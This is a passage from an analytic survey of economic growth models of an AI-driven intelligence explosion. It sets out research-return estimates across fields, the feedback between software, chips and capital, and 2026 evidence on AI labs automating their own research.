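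When m = 1.2, growth speeds up even though research productivity falls. After ten doublings, software is 1,024 times as efficient. Research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, has fallen by a factor of 256, a much steeper fall than in Thorstad's chip example. The decline compounds over many rounds, as Thorstad says, but the number of researchers compounds too. There are now 1,024 times as many, so growth is four times as fast as at the start.

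His chip example illustrates the same point. Hardware capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed to keep it doubling rose eighteenfold. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to hardware capacity, a little over four doublings would have supplied that increase. This shows that a large fall in research productivity can be small compared with the progress made in the meantime. It isn't evidence that hardware could have exploded, because chips did not design chips in those years and better hardware also required new factories.

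Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the speed of AI progress as the effort applied to improving AI ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Thorstad is also unconvinced by Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to stay low. But progress would accelerate even if recalcitrance rose, as long as effort rose faster.

The argument from harder ideas therefore doesn't show in general that self-improvement must slow down. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that defenders of an explosion need evidence about many orders of magnitude of progress. Favourable returns today are not enough, since λ/β has to stay above 1 as software improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar comparison between the strength of the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder. In its model, increasing difficulty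 can end a period of self-amplification.

Such a period could still be dramatic. Suppose that on the path with m = 1.2, β rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after ten doublings, so that m falls to 0.8. By then 3.75 years have passed and growth has reached 400% a year. Growth then halves with every five doublings and is back at 100% after another 3.75 years. Software has become about a million times as efficient, assuming that so large an improvement is physically possible, but there is no singularity.

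Davidson and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The temporary explosion described above suggests why someone concerned with safety might not care much whether growth is unbounded.

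### Are twice as many copies worth twice as many researchers?

The equation L = C·A assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, because the same computing power can then run twice as many AI systems of the same intelligence. Another of Thorstad's objections is that performance improves much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains. Such results would matter a great deal if A measured intelligence, but the equation avoids this objection because A measures efficiency.

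Ord therefore describes the model as one of an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and says that an actual intelligence explosion still has to be modelled. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable if the systems can already do research as well as people, but less so if they can't, since more copies may not fix what each copy does badly.

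*Rebooting the singularity* led to an online exchange about the value of copies. A commenter objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI system are identical, so asking five copies of a chatbot for research ideas may not make the best idea five times as good. Davidson's co-author answered with the example of an imaginary engineer, Ava. A company that hires more people must go further down its list of candidates, so the average new hire gets worse. If it could copy Ava instead, every addition would be as good as the first, and the copies could work on different problems and develop their own ideas. The commenter agreed that a few copies would be nearly that useful, but thought a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots.

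Suppose effective research effort is (C·A)^γ instead of C·A, so that it equals the number of copies when γ = 1. The combined exponent becomes m = φ + γλ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth explodes only if γ is above about 0.71. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 reduces m from 1.2 to 0.85, and growth fades.

Only the product γλ matters, so the dispute is about whether a value of λ estimated from human teams also applies to copies. If the estimate is low partly because additional hires are less talented, it understates what copies of a very good researcher could do. But if large human teams owe much of their success to disagreement between people who think differently, the estimate overstates what copies could do. Neither thought experiment shows which effect is larger.

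*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) extends the objection. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students must together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT language models. The paper calls this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Gains in capability increase the share of research tasks that AI can do. Gains in efficiency increase how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks that AI already does, so they act much like population growth. The equation L = C·A describes only efficiency gains. It therefore fits a future in which AI already matches the best human researchers better than it fits the years before that.

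### When people still do part of the work

AI does all the research in the cases above. If people still do some of it, the threshold is higher. Suppose effective research effort is (C·A)^a·H^(1−a), where H is a fixed number of human researchers and a measures how much of the research process AI has taken over. The combined exponent is then φ + a·λ. Trammell and Korinek derive the same threshold, φ = 1 − a·λ, for research that combines human labour and machines in this way. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, growth explodes only if a exceeds about 71%.

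Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, a leading AI company, the share of research and development work done by AI with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share doesn't measure a, because the work people still do may be more important or harder to do without. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

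The formula also assumes that more AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of people, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If substitution is harder than that, Trammell and Korinek find that human labour can keep limiting growth even when φ is above 1 − λ. As long as φ is below 1 and the remaining human tasks don't shrink, the long-run rate then returns to Jones's λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the human workforce. Improving the software still produces more AI researchers, but the tasks that only people can do end up limiting their progress.

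*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) draws a cautious conclusion from three models of the whole economy. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive, and growth can explode only if the population is growing. If the population shrinks, growth can collapse. In the second, AI effectively adds to the number of researchers, and growth can explode, collapse or settle at a constant rate, depending on how hard new ideas are to find. In the third, AI helps researchers build on earlier discoveries, and growth can settle at a steady long-run rate, which may or may not depend on population growth.

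In simulations with parameters chosen to fit American data, an explosion required a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination of values. When growth settles at a steady rate, AI can produce explosive growth only briefly, if the ideas it generates temporarily grow faster than their long-run rate.

This result conflicts with Ord's equation less than it appears to. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that could match people at all cognitive work as science fiction, so they ruled out the complete replacement of human researchers that L = C·A describes. That assumption was more natural in January 2024 than it is now. Their models remain useful for a period when AI speeds up research but people are still essential. They show that the explosion depends on whether better AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the problems.

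## How steeply returns to research fall, by field

Progress in AI software can explode on a fixed stock of chips only if λ/β is above 1. Researchers have estimated this ratio for the US economy, computer chips, a chess program and several kinds of AI. Their central estimates range from about 0.25 to about 5. The spread comes partly from real differences between fields and partly from differences in what each study counted as research and as progress.

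### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the semi-endogenous model, a technology eventually improves at the rate g = λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. If both rates have been steady for long enough, then

λ/β = g/n

The method gives only the ratio, so economists often set λ to 1 and report β alone.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to the United States. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by an average of 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so

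λ/β = 1.41/5.15 = 0.27

Doubling research effort would then raise productivity by only about 21% in the long run. Inverting the same figures gives a β/λ of 3.7, close to the 3.3 from Jones's data for 1950–1993.

Returns to research fell far less steeply for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity grew by 35% a year and research effort by 6.7%, which makes λ/β about 5 and β/λ about 0.2.

### The historical benchmark

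Both data sets come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise for scientists doesn't count as more research. For the whole economy, they divided investment in intellectual property, taken from the national accounts, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

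With λ set to 1, they put β at about 3.1 for the US economy and 0.2 for chips. Later work often keeps roughly the same ratio of β to λ but uses different values for each. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for technology as a whole, a ratio of 3.2.

Ideas got harder to find in both the American economy and chip research, but at very different rates. Between 1948 and 2014, American research effort rose thirtyfold while productivity rose by a factor of about 2.5. Chip research rose eighteenfold while chip capacity rose by a factor of about three million.

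Some of this contrast comes from the choice of units. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its owner twice as productive. For a feedback loop in AI, the natural unit is how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run, which neither series measures.

Bloom and his co-authors also had to choose fields where they could match the research to its results. They left out the falling price of light because it came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to count all the relevant research.

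### Disputed measures of research and progress

Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model, which allows for random fluctuations, to the same US data. It gives a λ/β of 0.25, close to the simple ratio. But research effort and productivity rose so closely together (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The researchers couldn't rule out λ = 0, which would mean extra research had no effect on productivity. If λ were 0, evidence at least this strong against it would still arise by chance 13% of the time.

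If λ were zero, g/n would be the ratio of two unrelated trends. Anyone with other reasons to believe that research raises productivity can still use the estimate. With λ restricted to positive values, the estimate has a standard error of only 0.056, which leaves it far below 1. But the US data alone don't establish that researchers produced the growth or that ideas became harder to find.

Research effort is also hard to measure. A college graduate of 1949 was a different kind of worker from one of 2015. As a field expands, it may also hire people who are less suited to research than its existing staff. If so, dividing spending by an average wage overstates how much effective research effort grew, and returns are better than estimated. Other critics found that different reasonable definitions of chip research gave different results.

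Research spending pays for equipment as well as people, so Bloom's figures describe what happens when both grow. Chan and colleagues point out that if the number of AI researchers grows while the stock of chips stays fixed, λ/β will be lower than a measure of this kind suggests. We therefore can't use the chip estimate of 5 to predict what software researchers could achieve without more hardware.

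Progress is no easier to measure, because measured productivity depends on the output data and on how economists estimate the contributions of labour and capital. China's productivity growth since 1978 is 3.6% a year in one data set and roughly zero in another, which would give very different estimates of the returns to research. Even with good data, some of the growth may come from moving workers and capital to better uses rather than from new ideas, in which case λ/β would be lower.

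Many earlier studies counted patents instead. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists some of their results, in which φ ranges from 0.02 to 1.44. The top of that range would mean an explosion even with a fixed number of researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the past century. Changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without more ideas, so these figures deserve less weight than the productivity data, even though the productivity data are also flawed.

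### A chess program with eleven years of records

At least one software project, the free chess program Stockfish, has cleaner data. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared public platform. Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish's playing strength from 2013 to 2024 to work out how much less computing time each version needed to play as well as earlier ones. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day.

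The 255 measurements of efficiency were enough to estimate both exponents, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. The ratio of λ to β is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so returns are probably a little below the threshold of 1, but the estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors away from it. This time the data favoured a model in which research effort matters.

The simple method divides the growth rate of efficiency, 55% a year, by the growth rate of tests, 23% a year. This gives a g/n of about 2.4, almost three times the better estimate.

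The semi-endogenous model suggests why. With the fitted exponents, testing that grows by 23% a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only 19% a year. But growth would fall to that rate slowly. If g is the efficiency growth rate, the gap between 1/g and its long-run value takes nearly eight years to halve, so an eleven-year record can consist largely of early, faster progress. A young field can look as if it has increasing returns simply because it hasn't yet slowed down. Estimates for AI risk the same error, and they rely on even shorter records.

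The chess estimate has weaknesses too. Tests use computing time, so they don't measure human effort alone. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case effort is partly a response to progress as well as a cause of it. A large part of the gain came in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. Such jumps are rare, and the estimate depends on how the model treats them.

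### AI software: one observation per field

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They estimated research effort from the number of people publishing on each subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. In image recognition, for instance, the computing power needed for training halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The number of authors doubled about every thirteen months, so the simple ratio is 13/9, or about 1.45.

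One average can't identify two exponents, so they used Bayesian statistics, starting with a very wide range of possible values and narrowing it with the single observation. For image recognition, this gave a central estimate of 1.44 and a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. The central estimate was 1.58 for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error; 1.08 for linear programming, a standard way of allocating limited resources; and 3.54 for SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

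The high figure for SAT solvers rests on weak evidence. Erdil and colleagues estimated the solvers' rate of progress by combining a remark in another paper, that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, with the rule of thumb that hardware performance doubles every two years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies most on the estimate for image recognition, which they consider more relevant to leading AI systems than the figures for chess or SAT solvers. They conclude that returns are probably above 1. They add that preliminary work at Epoch AI, the research group that produced the estimate, pointed to a ratio at least as high for large language models.

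The result is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency gains, and Erdil and colleagues' own survey includes slower ones. OpenAI had found that the computing power needed to train an image recogniser halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, rather than every nine. If the number of authors grew at the rate Erdil and colleagues used, λ/β would be about 0.8. The computing power needed to run a trained system halved every 15 months, which would give about 0.9.

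The amount of compute needed to run a system determines how many copies fit on a fixed stock of chips, but the published estimates for AI mostly use the compute needed for training. Chan and colleagues list this among the main uncertainties, because nobody knows whether research has similar returns for the two kinds of efficiency. Developers can also use more efficient training to build a more capable system instead of saving compute, and it's unclear how many extra researchers a gain in capability is worth.

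Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, extended the Bayesian method to language models, again using academic publications as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields include values well below 1.

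*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its default for software, citing Erdil and colleagues. This figure isn't a separate estimate, and neither is Forethought's. The case for returns above 1 in AI rests on a few average growth rates that several influential models share.

### What publication counts miss

Counting only papers on language models leaves out research in other fields that improves them. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which pass information between distant layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the inspiration came largely from work on image recognition. If the missing fields grew more slowly than the counted one, total research effort grew more slowly than the count, and λ/β is higher than estimated. This bias could be large, because a fashionable new field nearly always grows faster than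 related ones.

Growing compute probably pushes the estimates the other way. AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and their supply of chips has grown quickly. An estimate that counts only people attributes to them discoveries that depended on the extra chips. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, also bring much larger gains when training uses a lot of compute than when it uses little. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers might find fewer such improvements.

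Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate, using OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85% a year and spending on compute at about 130%. They weighted the two by their rough shares of research spending, a third for staff and two-thirds for compute, which makes total research effort grow by 115% a year. The efficiency of language models grew by about 110%, so

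λ/β = 110/115 = 0.96

Dividing by the growth of staff alone would give 1.3. So the estimate for the same company over the same years can fall above or below the threshold, depending on whether compute counts as research effort.

The rate of efficiency growth matters even more. Ho and Whitfill's 110% means efficiency triples each year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold for all software improvements combined. These two rates would put λ/β for OpenAI at 0.8 and 2.0 respectively. They themselves assume that efficiency, staff and compute all roughly triple each year, which makes the ratio about 1.

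| Field | Research effort measured by | λ/β | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and co-authors) | research spending divided by wages | 0.32 | – |
| US economy, 1948–2014 (Erdil and colleagues) | the same | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 if λ > 0 |
| Computer chips (Bloom and co-authors) | research spending divided by wages | about 5 | – |
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | tests per day | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
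| Linear programming (Erdil and colleagues) | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Image recognition (Erdil and colleagues) | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (Erdil and colleagues) | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (Erdil and colleagues) | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | publications | about 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| OpenAI (Ho and Whitfill) | staff and compute | 0.96 | – |
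| Leading AI companies (Cunningham and colleagues) | staff and compute | about 1 | – |

The ranges in the last column are 90% intervals. Only those for SAT solvers and language models lie wholly above 1. The intervals account only for uncertainty within the statistical model, not for the possibility that publications are a poor measure of research or that the rate of progress is wrong. The evidence suggests that returns in AI software are near the threshold, well above those of the whole economy, but it isn't strong enough to tell with any confidence whether they are above or below the threshold.

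The estimates based on staff and compute also describe growth in both inputs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if only the number of AI researchers grows, all their estimates, including those from publications, should fall by about two-thirds, to below 1. That calculation depends on how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this from data on four AI companies.

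### The ratio doesn't determine the speed

The pace of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a reliable value of λ/β would not determine it. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

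A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time multiplies progress by 2.6, even though some of them presumably duplicate one another's work. The data do little to support so high a value, since a single growth rate mostly constrains the ratio rather than λ itself. Erdil and colleagues' analysis of image recognition gives a similar central figure for λ, but its 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0.

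Halving both exponents, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, leaves their ratio unchanged and fits the same average growth rates. The tenfold acceleration would then take about 32 months instead of 17. Neither estimate is very useful as a forecast until someone can measure λ separately.

### How strong is the feedback today?

AI already does some of the research that improves it, so it may be possible to measure the loop directly. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into a single score. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

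- the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index;
- the number of index points gained from a given proportional increase in efficiency, about 6.5.

The feedback can sustain an acceleration by itself if the product is above 1, which requires each additional index point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

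To see how close AI is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which makes the strength of the loop 0.56.

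Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only human work, and research also needs compute, so the real strength is probably lower. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first number doubles and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, just below the 9%. Their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right.

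The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he cites the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers, that gap would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is plausible, since technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Those gains would leave the loop between 3.6 and 7 times too weak.

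These figures describe a period in which people still do much of the research, so they aren't estimates of λ/β. If AI took over all of it, and twice the efficiency meant twice the research effort, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, and the strength of the loop would equal the first number, which studies of returns try to measure. So a weak loop today doesn't rule out an explosion after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the second number to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

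### What recent progress reveals

The length of task that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and counts the tasks a system completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public systems now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

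In the semi-endogenous model, the rate of progress is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so fast progress alone doesn't show that returns are strong. If software efficiency triples every year, λ/β is 2 when research effort grows by 73% a year, 1 when it triples and 0.5 when it grows ninefold. METR's measure also tracks efficiency only indirectly, because more training compute lengthens the tasks AI can complete even if nobody finds a better algorithm.

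An acceleration in progress is ambiguous for the same reason. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If those agents accounted for an average of 5% of research spending, growth at that pace would raise the yearly growth of research effort by about 46 percentage points, from around 110%. Progress would then speed up by about two-fifths even if λ/β stayed the same. To tell whether returns were high, one would have to subtract the part of the acceleration that came from the extra effort.

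In August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a human employee worked. Li and colleagues similarly point out that running time isn't the same as effective research, and that OpenAI's compute was growing too.

Google DeepMind's evidence seems to point the other way. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

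Naam also argues that there are no signs of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. The growing need for resources shows only that β is positive, as Thorstad's examples did, not that it exceeds λ. And while people are still involved in most changes, runaway acceleration might not have begun even if λ/β is well above 1. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the simple model of partial automation has it beginning once about 72% of the research process is automated. Steady progress in 2026 is therefore evidence about how far automation has gone, but only weak evidence about returns.

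Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported on in late November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because AI may have contributed a lot while problems became harder at about the same rate, which would leave the trend unchanged. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on an index and a count of code changes, while the interview offers only an executive's judgement.

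If acceleration begins, it may take a while to recognise. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would have to see to distinguish it from steady growth. This observer knows the initial rate of progress, the exact acceleration to look for and the date of every improvement. With λ − β = 0.39, improvements of 1% each and a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 130 improvements, by which point software would be 3.6 times as efficient. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, reaching that point would take more than half a year. Real observers know far less, and would also need to find out whether growing inputs had caused the acceleration.

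Better evidence would have to come mostly from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. This experiment could separate the contribution of researchers from that of compute, which records of recent progress can't do while both are growing so quickly.

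## Several technologies and growing capital reinforcing one another

With a fixed stock of chips, returns in AI software are so close to the threshold that progress could either explode or fade. But AI can also help design better chips, and a richer economy can buy more of them. Growth can explode when these feedback loops operate together, even if each would fade by itself.

### When output pays for the researchers

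In one of the examples that Aghion and colleagues give, people make all the goods and machines do all the research. Capital K, the stock of machines, takes the place of researchers in the idea production function:

Ȧ = K·A^φ

Output is A·L, where A is the level of ideas and L is a constant workforce, and a constant share of output goes into new machines that do research. Better ideas raise output, and higher output adds more machines to research. Growth then explodes if φ is above 0, whereas with a fixed research effort φ would have to be above 1.

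If capital grew exactly in step with A, this would follow at once, because Ȧ would be proportional to A^(1+φ). In fact capital lags behind, so the proof takes a little more work. Choose units so that the yearly addition to capital equals A, and ignore wear and tear. The growth rates are then

g_A = K·A^(φ−1) and g_K = A/K

1. The two rates can't stay equal. If they did, A/K would be constant and so would g_K, but g_A = (K/A)·A^φ would keep rising. Eventually A grows faster than K.
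2. Multiply the two rates together. K cancels, which leaves g_A·g_K = A^φ.
3. Since g_A is the larger rate, its square is greater than A^φ, so g_A is greater than A^(φ/2).

A growth rate that rises at least as fast as a positive power of A reaches infinity at a finite date.

With λ = 1, the condition φ > 0 is the same as β < λ, the threshold for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. In Ord's equation, the extra researchers come from better software, which lets the same chips run more of them. Here, the economy adds researchers by building more machines, which never get better at research.

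For technology as a whole, Jones's post-war data put φ at about −2 if λ is 1, which is far too low for an explosion. Aghion and colleagues consider whether φ might be higher for machines. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI system that could absorb much more of the literature might avoid this problem. But if good ideas are running out, AI would not change how many are left to find. The historical estimate of φ reflects both causes, so it may be too low for AI, but nobody knows by how much.

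In Aghion and colleagues' Type I example, machines make all the goods instead, and technology (A) improves at a constant rate. Capital's growth rate is proportional to A, so it rises without limit. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, points out that technology doesn't have to improve that quickly for this to happen. With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, A still eventually passes any given level, and so does capital's growth rate.

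### Partial automation and a corrected proof

Another of the chapter's examples has machines doing only part of the work in both places:

Y = A^σ·K^α·N^(1−α)

Ȧ = K^b·L^λ·A^φ

Here N is the number of people making goods and L the number doing research, both constant. The exponent α is the share of production tasks that machines do, and b is their share of research tasks. (Aghion and colleagues write β for b, but β already means 1 − φ here.) As before, σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Growth explodes if

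σ/(1 − α) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

The first factor is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when A rises by 1%. It is larger than σ because new machines produce some of the output that pays for further machines. The second factor is the percentage by which A eventually rises when capital rises by 1%. If the product of the two factors is above 1, a 1% increase in A raises capital by enough to eventually raise A by more than another 1%.

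In the chapter's numerical example, machines do half the tasks in both sectors and φ is also a half. The left side is then 2σ, so growth explodes if σ is above a half, even though neither sector is fully automated.

But a φ of a half is high for a whole economy. Suppose A stands for productivity, so that σ = 1, and that 1 − φ = 3. If machines did all the research but only a third of production, the left side would be 1.5 × 1/3, or 0.5. Growth would explode only if they also did more than two-thirds of production. If they did half the research, they would need to do more than 83% of production.

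The condition is correct, but the last step of the published proof was wrong. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof. Jones suspected that a simpler one existed and asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. He published its answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) and wrote that he wished he had thought of it himself in 2017.

The trick is to replace capital and knowledge with x = K^(1−α) and y = A^(1−φ). This removes each quantity from its own growth equation. Ignoring wear and tear again, what remains is

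ẋ ∝ y^p and ẏ ∝ x^q, with p = σ/(1 − φ) and q = b/(1 − α)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The product pq is exactly the left side of the condition. Dividing one equation by the other shows that x^(q+1) eventually grows in proportion to y^(p+1). Substituting this into the second equation gives

ẏ ∝ y^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

This is the one-variable equation again, with an exponent above 1 exactly when pq is above 1. In the numerical example with σ = 1, p is 2 and q is 1, so the exponent is 1.5. Wear and tear doesn't change this, because it grows only in proportion to x and the feedback eventually outgrows it.

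Trammell drew a stronger conclusion from this example than the chapter did. As machines take over the last production tasks, 1 − α shrinks to zero and the left side grows without limit. Fully automating both goods production and research therefore always leads to a singularity in this model, no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thought this could have been the chapter's main result, and noted that it "is not even quite stated".

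The loop depends on people investing part of their income. The economist Seth Benzell, reviewing the same chapter by Aghion and colleagues, objected to its assumption that people always invest a constant share. In models he had worked on, the young save out of their wages and the old spend. Automation in these models shifts income from the young to the old, so saving falls, sometimes by enough to make later generations poorer. A lower but constant investment share would only delay the explosion, since that share doesn't appear in the condition. But if the share kept falling as automation spread, the condition would no longer guarantee an explosion.

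### Software that improves chips, and chips that improve software

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the semi-endogenous model to several technologies, each of which can speed up research on the others. The case of two technologies shows how this works. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H the efficiency of chips, with growth rates

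g_S ∝ S^(−β_S)·H^u and g_H ∝ H^(−β_H)·S^v

The difficulty parameters β_S and β_H are both positive, so neither technology could keep up its growth alone. The exponents u and v measure the cross-spillovers: u is how strongly better chips speed up software research, and v is how strongly better software speeds up chip research. Growth explodes if

u·v > β_S·β_H

To see why, suppose chips improve at a steady rate. Software's growth rate then settles at u/β_S times that rate. If software improves steadily instead, the growth rate of chips settles at v/β_H times software's. The product of the two ratios measures the strength of the feedback between chips and software, and growth speeds up if it is above 1.

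For example, suppose both difficulty parameters are 0.5, both spillovers are 0.6, and both technologies start out improving by 20% a year. The product of the spillovers (0.36) is greater than the product of the difficulty parameters (0.25), so growth accelerates, slowly at first, and reaches a singularity after 50 years. Without the spillovers, growth would have fallen to 3.3% a year by then.

The link has to run both ways. If software research benefits from better chips but chip research gains nothing from better software, v is zero and no value of u is large enough. In Aghion and colleagues' last example, the link runs in only one direction, so the example depends on progress in cognitive ability exploding by itself. That progress then speeds up innovation in physical work, where productivity also explodes unless it reaches a firm physical limit.

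### The condition for a whole economy

Davidson and colleagues' full condition adds capital and all other technology to software and chips:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)·β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does instead of people. The subscripts stand for goods production (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and research on all other technology (A). Each β is the difficulty parameter for one kind of research, and α is the share of income that goes to capital.

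The size of the AI workforce equals software efficiency times chip efficiency times the amount of capital, so its growth rate, x, is the sum of their growth rates. Suppose the number of people is fixed, λ is 1, and research effort in each field combines AI and human labour with exponents f and 1 − f.

- AI does a share f_S of software research, so effort there grows at f_S·x. By Jones's formula, software efficiency grows at f_S·x/β_S.
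- In the same way, chip efficiency grows at f_H·x/β_H and other technology at f_A·x/β_A.
- Capital grows at the same rate as output. AI labour in production adds f_Y·x to this rate. Other technology adds its own growth rate divided by 1 − α, since new machines help to produce further machines.

The contributions add up to x times the left side of the condition. If the left side is above 1, growth in the AI workforce makes it grow even faster. With only software and chips, this is the same as the condition on spillovers, provided that β_S and β_H in that condition measure the difficulty that remains after accounting for each technology's help to its own research.

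Davidson and colleagues use difficulty parameters of about 1 for software and 0.2 for chips, and for other technology the economy-wide estimate of about 3.1. With capital's share at a third, the terms at full automation are:

| What AI takes over | Term at full automation |
|---|---|
| Production of goods | 1 |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 |
| Chip research | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| Research on other technology | 1/(0.67 × 3.1) = 0.48 |

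The total is 7.48. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, growth explodes once that share exceeds 1/7.48, or about 13%. If AI works only on software and chip research, the terms add up to 6 and the share needed is 17%. For chip research alone it is 20%.

With these rounded values, fully automating software research alone gives exactly 1, so it is very close to the threshold. Production is too, since machines that build machines produce steady exponential growth until better technology adds to it.

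Feedback loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth can easily be strong enough together. If AI does half of software research and 12% of chip research, the software term is 0.5 and the chip term is 0.6. Either loop would fade by itself because its term is below 1, but the two add up to 1.1, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

Forethought puts the odds that each fully automated loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. It thinks acceleration is even more likely when all three operate. The 50% fits a software term of 1. But a chip term of 5 is so far above the threshold that odds of only 65% imply a lot of doubt about either the estimate or the model.

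### A singularity within six years

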